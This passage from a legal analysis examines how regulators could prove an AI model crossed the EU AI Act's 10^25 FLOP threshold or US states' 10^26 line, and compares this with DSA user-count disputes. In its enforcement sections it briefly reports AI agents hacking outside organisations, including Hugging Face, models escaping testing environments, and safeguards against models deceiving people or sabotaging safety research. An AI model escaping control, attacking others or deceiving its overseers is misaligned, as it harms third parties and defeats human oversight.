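| 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Yes |

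The provider in the second row can follow the guidelines fully and still be wrong. It estimated honestly, stayed within the margin and got a number below the threshold, so it didn't notify. But the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities depends on the computation the provider actually used. If that was 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption has applied all along. The Commission would find it awkward to fine a provider for following the Commission's own guidelines, but the guidelines can't change the Act, and a court would have to decide what obligations the provider had in the meantime.

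Under the guidelines, the reported figure counts as if it were exact. Because providers can choose their estimation method, one near the threshold may have some choice over which side its figure falls on. Suppose its chip records give 1.05 × 10^25 and its parameter count gives 9.5 × 10^24. The two estimates are well within 30% of each other, and the guidelines don't say which one to report. The Commission could have added a guard band by requiring providers to notify whenever the true figure might be over the threshold. They would then notify from about 7.7 × 10^24, because 30% more than that is 10^25.

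"Best judgement" also makes a breach hard to prove. If a provider sincerely believed its figure, an estimate that was 50% too low doesn't prove that it failed to estimate properly. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and in a dispute those notes could be more useful than the figure.

### What counts as training compute

The guidelines spell out what the legal definition of training compute covers, and an outside estimate may not cover the same things. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by combining the weights of earlier models, it also counts the compute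 that went into those models.

A provider can leave out the compute used for safety testing and other evaluation, research that only added to its staff's knowledge, failed experiments in making synthetic data, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model, whose outputs help to train another model.

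Suppose M's developer used its chips like this:

| Use of the chips | Compute | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Generating private training data | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Training reward models | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Failed experiments and evaluations | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The total that counts under the Act is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. Two researchers can get different totals without making an arithmetic mistake. One estimates compute from parameters and training tokens and gets 6 × 10^24, which covers only the main run. The other estimates it from how long the whole cluster was busy and gets 1.35 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

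A small model can learn so much from a larger parent model's outputs that it scores as if it had used far more compute than its legal total. The benchmark method would then overestimate its compute, even though its capabilities are real.

Some of the distinctions are also open to argument. Compute used to generate examples that the provider then discarded counts, but compute used in a failed experiment in generating examples doesn't. If M's developer classed its 2 × 10^24 FLOP as a failed experiment, its total would fall to 7.5 × 10^24. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count either, so a provider could perhaps lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. An outsider would need the developer's records and a good understanding of what each run was for to dispute any of this.

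### When the provider says nothing

If M's developer hasn't notified the Commission, the presumption doesn't help the Commission yet, because M's compute is the fact in dispute. Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate an unnotified model if it "becomes aware" that the model presents systemic risks. That phrase sets no standard of proof, and paragraph 45 doesn't add one, since it describes a provider whose model *does* meet the condition. Both the Act and the guidelines require the provider to rebut the presumption, but neither states who must prove the compute figure.

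The Commission probably has to prove that a model crossed 10^25 FLOP, because it would be taking the decision against the provider, and the EU courts make it prove its case in merger cases. If the standard is "more likely than not", the 69% probability for M is enough, but a good lawyer for the provider would cite the 42% probability, which accounts for how rare large models are. The provider could also ask for a higher standard because it faces a fine. The presumption of innocence limits how far the law can require the provider to prove its own case.

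The Commission's position is weaker still if the developer ends its silence and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because the Commission can't refute that figure with an estimate as rough as M's. It would need to find something wrong in the developer's documents or better evidence elsewhere.

### Asking for the figure

The simplest way around the problem is for the European Commission to ask the provider. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep under the Act, or any other information it needs to check compliance. A question about training compute fits this power well, because a provider that is over the threshold and hasn't notified the Commission is breaching Article 52. The Commission doesn't first have to show that the provider has probably broken the law, so the estimate for Model M would be more than enough reason to ask.

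The Commission's power to request "any other information" matters for open-source models, because their providers don't have to keep some of the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Whether the documents must exist can therefore depend on the same compute figure that the Commission would look for in them. The Commission can ask for the figure directly instead.

The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a news report from August 2026. But the fine doesn't establish how much compute M used, and Article 91 has no rule that lets the Commission treat an outside estimate as correct when the provider refuses to answer.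 A court might still hold the refusal against the provider.

If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists access through an API (which lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. Evaluations are a poor way to measure training compute, because running a model shows what it can do and the source code might reveal its size, but neither necessarily shows how much data the developer trained it on.

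Evaluations are more useful if the Commission tries to prove a model's capabilities instead of its compute. A model can qualify under Article 51 by having high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. The AI Office could test M and compare it with the most advanced models. It would then have to prove high-impact capabilities directly, and the provider could dispute much more, including the choice of tests. The Commission can settle some of these disputes in advance by adopting further rules on benchmarks.

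The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and even a speculative estimate above 10^25 FLOP could satisfy it.

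An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel because it may have consequences for the provider, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request for information with the support of only a third of its members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. For a dispute about compute, a request for information looks better because it needs fewer votes and can be used to seek the missing figure.

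Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after an alert about a concrete risk, but it doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. This gap probably makes little difference, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

Businesses that build on M can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but only to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so a business would have to complain that M's developer is breaching the safety duties in Article 55. That complaint succeeds only if M has systemic risk.

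### Designation from cost, time and energy

Annex XIII may let the Commission use outside estimates more directly. The excerpt on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists criteria for deciding whether a model is equivalent to one with high-impact capabilities, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and the training compute. The compute can be given in FLOP or "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training. The excerpt doesn't limit these estimates to the provider's own.

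An NVIDIA H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so a training run needs about 6.9 million chip-hours to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $14 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run uses about 10 gigawatt-hours. The price and the power draw are assumptions, and an outsider would often have to guess them. A newer chip that performs twice as many FLOP for the same energy would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP using 10 gigawatt-hours.

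The 10^25 threshold doesn't decide an Annex XIII case, so an estimate like this wouldn't have to show whether M is above or below it. Recital 111, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. In an FAQ on the same site, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A vague compute estimate could therefore support a designation if there is also good evidence about what M can do.

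To use Annex XIII, the Commission has to give up the presumption and make the whole case for equivalence. The developer's duties begin only when the Commission notifies it of the decision, so if M was above the threshold all along, the developer avoids those duties until then. Annex XIII therefore works reasonably well for bringing M under the rules but poorly for punishing its developer for hiding the figure.

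### Firms that modify someone else's model

The guidelines have a rule for missing compute figures, but it applies to firms that take someone else's model and train it further. Such a firm can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the firm has to know how much compute the original developer used.

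If the firm can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed one. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm becomes a provider when it uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These substitutes are strict because they use the compute thresholds for the two kinds of model, and the original model may have used far more. If it used 10^26 FLOP, a firm that knows this can use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP on changes before it becomes a provider. A firm that doesn't know can use only a tenth of that, so it has a reason to find out the real figure, even though the original developer is withholding it.

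The firm might not know which substitute to use for M, because that depends on whether M has systemic risk. Suppose the firm used 10^24 FLOP to modify M. That is well under the higher substitute but about 30 times the lower one. If the firm relies on the outside estimate of 2 × 10^25, its limit is 6.7 × 10^24. But the guidelines don't explain whether having a figure that could be off by a factor of ten counts as being able to estimate M's compute. If M were on the Commission's list, the firm would at least know that the higher substitute applies.

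The Commission could have written a similar default for its own use, such as a rule for what to assume when a provider won't give its figure, but it would have had a weaker legal basis. The Commission devised the one-third test itself, since the Act doesn't specify when a modifying firm becomes a provider. The 10^25 presumption, however, is in the Act, and guidelines can't change the fact that triggers it.

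### The argument over an outdated threshold

The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. It then raised the compute figure in its test for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP, explaining that several smaller models among its earlier examples had come from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research. It couldn't change the 10^25 threshold through guidelines. Article 51(3) requires it to do that by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

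By April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

There is a good case for raising the threshold. The Act is meant for the most advanced models, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about fifty times the threshold amount of compute. The Commission also accepts that the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve. A provider whose model is slightly over 10^25 FLOP might therefore rebut the presumption fairly easily, but it would still have to prepare a notification and take on the duties while it waited for a decision. Many such cases would also take up the AI Office's time. Lawfare's *How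 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Raising the threshold would only move the problem of proof to larger models. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, M would have about a one in eight chance of exceeding it under the bell curve, so the Commission could reasonably leave M alone. But a model with an estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then present the same problem that M does now.

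A low threshold also makes providers report their compute, even if many of them then show that their models aren't among the most advanced. The Act currently uses 10^25 FLOP for both reporting compute and the safety duties. If the main difficulty is that the Commission doesn't have the figures, it might do better to set a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for the safety duties.

### The first requests for information

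The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

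Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. She didn't mention any questions about training compute. She said the Commission hadn't sent the security questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

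This fits what observers expected. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would probably begin with safety and security. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The legal question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

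Disputes over compute are more likely to involve developers near the threshold, whose models attract less attention. In these disputes, the whistleblower tool that Mätzler says the AI Office has also launched may be more useful than another outside estimate. An employee who worked on the training run could tell the office how many chips it used and for how long, and perhaps which computation the developer decided not to count.

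## State AI laws in the US with a line at 10^26 FLOP

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Exceeding the EU threshold creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, which the provider can try to rebut. In the state laws, the compute figure is part of the definition of a covered model, so a developer can't avoid its duties by showing that its model is harmless. Nor can a state impose those duties on a model below the threshold by showing that it's dangerous.

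### Who has duties under each law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, so a model can cross the line after its release. If the original run used 9.5 × 10^25 operations and two updates use 3 × 10^24 each, the second update takes the total to 1.01 × 10^26.

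A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Only large frontier developers face the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

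New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments align the act with SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI quotes a definition of "frontier model" with the same figure of 10^26. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no explicit limit of that kind.

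Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The definitions in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, match California's almost word for word. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that some duties, including the audits, start a year after the law takes effect. The maximum penalties in the Illinois bill are the same as those the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 lists for New York.

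| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration with the state | None | Disclosure statement | Yearly disclosure statement |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

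### Nobody has to report the compute figure

SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell anyone how much compute they used. The report that accompanies a new model must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The law gives the state no special power to demand training records and contains no presumption about compute. It does ban false statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework, but a false compute figure might not count as either.

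Illinois comes closest to a duty to notify. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. The agency decides on the form and can require other information, so it could add a question about compute. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, New York's disclosure statement contains similar information. Developers file it with the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules and could perhaps ask for compute figures too.

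Only developers over the line would have to answer that question, even if it were on the form. If M's developer believes or pretends that it's below the line, it files nothing. The Illinois agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, but a company missing from the list is as ambiguous as a missing notification in the EU.

The audits have the same gap, because a developer hires an auditor only once it qualifies as a large frontier developer. They could still reveal a great deal about a company that already qualifies. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job and checks, among other things, whether the company published the required report for each new frontier model. To check this properly, the auditor would need to know which of the company's models had crossed 10^26 FLOP.

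### What California would have to prove

In ordinary California civil cases, a party must prove the facts its claim depends on, usually by a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* that this standard is also the default in federal civil cases. To win a penalty under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer trained a frontier model, that its corporate group had enough revenue, and that it broke one of the law's duties. Revenue is much easier to prove than compute because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities.

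Model M is probably below the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the attorney general would face the same difficulty with a model whose estimate is ten times higher as the European Commission faces with M. An expert witness would also have to defend the estimate, and a California judge can exclude expert opinion that rests on speculation.

SB 53 shifts the burden of persuasion in just one place. An employee who sues over retaliation for whistleblowing must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the whistleblowing contributed to the alleged retaliation. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. Because the legislature shifted the burden explicitly here, a court is unlikely to read a similar rule into the definition of a frontier model. The employee may also have to prove the compute figure, because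 this protection applies only to people who work for frontier developers.

### How the state could get the records

The attorney general doesn't need proof to file a lawsuit. Plaintiffs can allege facts "on information and belief", which means they have reason to think the facts are true but can't yet confirm them. An outside estimate above 10^26 FLOP would be a respectable basis for such an allegation. Once the case begins, discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) lets the state request chip logs and cloud invoices, question engineers under oath, and ask the developer to admit or deny that it crossed the threshold.

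Staying silent is riskier for M's developer in California than in Brussels. If the developer disobeys a court order to produce its records, a California judge can treat the disputed fact as established. The state's Evidence Code also lets a judge or jury consider whether a party failed to explain the evidence against it or deliberately suppressed evidence. A weak estimate could therefore succeed because the developer withheld records or didn't explain the evidence.

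The attorney general can also issue subpoenas before suing, under general investigative powers that don't come from SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI in late September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation concerned incidents involving the company's models, including a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that's accurate, a subpoena to M's developer might produce very little until a court enforced it.

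Whistleblowers could be quicker, but SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs and knows exactly how many chips M used may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### Did GPT-5 cross the line?

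OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI concluded that it used less than GPT-4.5, which Epoch had estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so that figure is a rough upper limit for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 would be over 10^26 only if the estimate were too low by a factor of at least 1.6. On the bell curve, the chance of this is about 25% if the estimate is good to within a factor of three, 37% for a factor of ten and 42% for a factor of 31. If GPT-5 did use less compute than GPT-4.5, the chance that it is over 10^26 is lower.

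An enforcer with only Epoch AI's analysis would lose, because the analysis would help OpenAI's defense. It wouldn't prove that GPT-5 was under the line either. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. It cites a projected rise in OpenAI's research and development spending on compute, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Counting experiments probably wouldn't help the state, because SB 53 counts compute used to train the model and doesn't mention separate experiments.

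The state would benefit more from finding out how much compute OpenAI used after pretraining, the first stage of training, on a broad data set. Epoch compares "training compute", while Transformer describes the same finding as less *pretraining* compute. The difference matters under SB 53, which also counts the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, and Epoch thinks OpenAI concentrated on this later work for GPT-5. If pretraining took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would cross the line if later training took more than another 5 × 10^25. A subpoena for GPT-5 should therefore cover the compute used at each stage, including later updates.

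GPT-5 came out before SB 53 took effect, so its original release couldn't have broken the law. Whether OpenAI as a company is over the line is now largely moot. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which doesn't by itself put it above 10^26. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published the framework SB 53 requires, and that it is "confident" it complies with the law. If OpenAI thought it was below the line, it could more easily have said so. The question is moot for xAI too if Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 is roughly right. Even if that figure could be off by a factor of ten, the chance that Grok 4 is over the line is about 88%.

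The question still matters for individual models, because even the largest developers release smaller ones that may not need a report. It also matters for companies with high revenue and mid-sized models. A small AI lab owned by a big company could easily fall into this group, since SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has publicly accused OpenAI more than once of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model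 also had long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches that year. OpenAI's May framework commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the safety reports for three releases since then, most recently GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI answered that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and that the May document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. The accusation about missing tiers looks like the stronger of the two, because anyone can check whether a published report contains a tier.

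It's unclear whether the attorney general has acted on either of them. The November lawsuit is about the cyberattack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, and its first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. Under the statute, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. But the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still argue that OpenAI breached SB 53.

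In its reported answers, OpenAI doesn't dispute that its models are over 10^26 FLOP. The arguments are about what OpenAI promises in its frameworks and whether it kept those promises, so these disputes haven't yet tested how a state would prove a compute figure.

### Federal challenges and a line that outsiders can check

President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside organisations would assess the safety frameworks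 of "very large" developers. The bill also defines "AI-related development expenditures", which accountants could audit more easily than FLOP.

California may change the definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the thresholds. The department must consider "external verifiability" and aim for definitions that people other than the developer can check and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

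It is hard to find a measure that developers can predict before training and outsiders can check. Outsiders can check a model's benchmark scores, but nobody knows them until the model is trained. The developer can plan its compute in advance, but outsiders can't see how much it uses. Spending on chips and cloud services might be a reasonable compromise, because the developer budgets for it and its suppliers have their own records. But those records would show the company's total spending, so the state would still have to work out how much went into a particular model.

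## Counting users under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, sets a threshold that outsiders can check more easily than one based on training compute. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, have extra duties, such as assessing the risks they pose to society and undergoing independent audits. A platform has the best records of its own traffic, but other companies estimate that traffic from outside and sell the results. The European Commission, which decides which services meet the threshold, can therefore have two conflicting figures.

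### The figure platforms publish

All but the smallest platform companies must publish a user figure, whether or not they cross the legal threshold. Article 24(2), quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Digital Services Act 'active recipients' guidance fails to illuminate*, requires a monthly average over the past six months, updated every six months. Platforms don't have to send the figure to the Commission unless the Commission or a national regulator asks for it. A missing figure is usually a visible breach, whereas a provider that sends no notification under the AI Act may have a model below the threshold.

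The DSA's term for a user is "active recipient". *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* (Garot, 2026) explains how the General Court, the EU's lower court, has interpreted it. A person counts if they see information that the platform hosts, even if they don't click on it or buy anything. A platform can't exclude people for not registering or for refusing cookies. It can exclude accidental visits, and bots where possible, and it shouldn't count the same person twice. The court noted that the minimum visit length can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A platform with close to 45 million users could move above or below that threshold by choosing a different minimum.

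Article 33(3) lets the Commission set a single counting method in a delegated act, but by July 2026 it had only published guidance.

In its latest designations, in August 2026, the Commission named ChatGPT a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox very large platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT has the duties that come with designation because of how many people use it, regardless of how much compute OpenAI used to train its models.

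### What the Commission can use instead

Article 33(4) lists three kinds of evidence the Commission can base a designation on: the figure the platform published, information the platform supplied on request, and "any other information available to the Commission". Under the next sentence, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, a platform's failure to publish its figure or answer a request "shall not prevent the Commission from designating" it. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model that its provider hasn't notified, but it doesn't expressly let the Commission use any available information to decide whether the model crossed 10^25 FLOP.

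If the Commission relies on other information, it must first give the platform ten working days to comment on its preliminary findings. A platform that thinks the outside estimate is wrong can use that time to produce a better figure, but the Commission can go ahead if it doesn't.

The article mainly prevents a platform from arguing that the Commission can't decide without the platform's own data. The burden of persuasion stays with the Commission, which still has to conclude that the platform has at least 45 million users, and the platform's silence isn't proof that it does. The article doesn't set a standard of proof.

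This power is more useful for counting users than it would be for measuring compute, because estimates of users are probably more accurate. An analytics company can observe a sample of the people who visit a website, but nobody outside a developer can observe a sample of its training run. Suppose an analytics company estimates that a silent platform has 60 million users and is 90% sure that the figure is right to within a factor of 1.5. If the error follows the bell curve used for Model M, the platform is 88% likely to be over the threshold. Although this estimate is only a third above the threshold and M's is twice its threshold, the smaller error makes this one much better evidence.

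Outside estimates can still be wrong because analytics companies often count browsers and devices rather than people. They can count someone with a phone and a laptop twice. As with compute, the estimate may be accurate for a slightly different quantity from the one the law uses.

### Zalando's 83 million visitors

Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell on its site through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes the site an online platform under the DSA, because that is the only part where Zalando hosts information from others. The Commission designated the site in April 2023, relying on Zalando's estimate that it had about 83 million monthly users in total. Zalando argued that only about 31 million of them counted, a figure it had calculated from the value of its partners' sales.

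The General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge in September 2025. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the judgment, explains that the court rejected the 31 million figure because people can see a partner's product without buying it, so the value of sales doesn't show how many people saw partners' information.

Zalando's figure of 31 million users was very probably too low, as a rough calculation shows. If Zalando got that figure by multiplying its total by its partners' share of sales, the share was about 37%. Suppose that partners also account for 37% of the product pages people view, and that each visitor looks at two products at random. The chance that neither belongs to a partner is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. The other 60% of visitors, about 50 million people, see at least one partner's product, which puts Zalando above the legal threshold. Visitors who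 look at more products are more likely to see one. Real shoppers don't choose at random, so the 50 million is only a rough estimate.

Zalando couldn't provide a better figure. One reason, according to the press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), is that Zalando and a partner shared a single page when they sold the same product, and customers learned who the seller was only after, for example, choosing a size. Because Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen partners' information from those who hadn't, the court allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million as having seen it.

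The law firm Gouache, in *Presumption of exposure to third-party content*, fairly describes this as a presumption, which Zalando could have rebutted. According to A&L Goodbody, the court accepted that Zalando could count only the people who had seen partners' information if it had a reliable way to do so. In effect, Zalando had a burden of production, and it lost because it couldn't produce a reliable breakdown. This seems reasonable, since Zalando designed the pages and nobody else could have recorded who saw partners' information.

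Garot also reports the court's view that overcounting isn't a problem for designation, because all that matters is whether a platform has reached the threshold, while undercounting would defeat the law's purpose. This is true for a platform with 83 million users that reports 90 million, but a platform with 40 million that reports 50 million gets duties it shouldn't have. The court's position makes more sense as a judgement that *E*, the harm from wrongly exempting a platform, is larger than *R*, the harm from wrongly regulating one.

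Zalando complained that platforms count users differently, so some report too many and others too few. The court treated this as a sign that some platforms might be breaking the rules, not as a fault in the DSA. Each platform is responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't undercount.

The same reasoning could apply to a dispute about compute if a developer supplied a total but couldn't break it down. In the earlier example, M's developer used 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP on all its work, of which only 9.5 × 10^24 counted towards the threshold. If it couldn't separate its failed experiments and other exempt work from the rest, a court following *Zalando* could let the Commission count everything, and M would exceed the threshold. But the Commission would first need the total. Zalando supplied its own total, so the case doesn't settle what an outside estimate can prove against a firm that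 supplies nothing.

### Pornhub, XVideos and Stripchat

The Commission's designations of three adult sites in December 2023 come closer to that problem. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had published a user count below 45 million. A spokesman told Brussels Signal (2024, *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement*) that the Commission had "erred" and that the designation was surprising given the company's "significantly lower published figures".

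It is unclear which outside data the Commission used for the three designations. About three weeks earlier, it had used estimates from two analytics companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, to calculate the fees that large platforms pay for their supervision, but that doesn't prove it relied on the same companies to designate the adult sites.

Aylo went to court in March 2024. It also asked the court to suspend one of its new duties, publishing a searchable archive of the advertisements on Pornhub. The General Court's order on that request, *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024), shows that three of Aylo's four arguments concerned Article 33, the article on designation. The court's president started with the fourth, about the archive, and found it serious enough to need a full hearing, so he didn't have to assess the other three at that stage. But he refused to suspend the duty, and Aylo lost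 its appeal in September 2024. XVideos made a similar request and also lost.

EU courts presume that the Commission's decisions are lawful until a court annuls them, and a legal challenge doesn't normally suspend them. Pornhub therefore has to comply while it argues that it never had enough users. At a hearing in November 2025, Aylo argued that the Commission had relied on flawed data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status*). Peers still listed the case as pending in October 2026, nearly three years after the designation. If Aylo is right, the harm of wrongly regulating Pornhub includes all the work it has done to comply in the meantime.

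The XVideos case won't answer the question because it ended without a judgment. Garot reports that the court removed it from its register in February 2026, along with a challenge by XNXX, another adult site. The designations of both sites remain in force.

Stripchat did get a judgment. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, as the DSA requires when a platform has stayed below 45 million users for a year, but its operator, Technius, continued with the case. At the hearing, Technius argued that new user data showed Stripchat should never have been designated, as Brandstätter reports in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. Technius may also have had money at stake, because in February 2026 it brought a separate case against a supervisory fee the Commission had set in November 2025.

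The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 joined the case on the Commission's side. It argued in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any platform's attempt to avoid designation. On that view, the Commission can't simply accept a low published user count.

The General Court dismissed Technius's case on 14 October 2026. According to the summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), Technius still had an interest in a ruling even though Stripchat was no longer designated. The court then considered whether the threshold was lawful, whether the Commission had given adequate reasons, and whether it had respected Technius's right to be heard. None of the legal points in the summary is specifically about the accuracy of the user estimate. The closest is the principle of good administration, which includes a duty to examine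 the facts carefully.

Technius may have used new data too late in any case. EU courts generally judge a decision by the information available when the Commission made it. A platform that disputes an outside estimate should therefore produce its best data in the ten working days before the designation, because better data two years later may not help.

### The fees charged to Meta and TikTok

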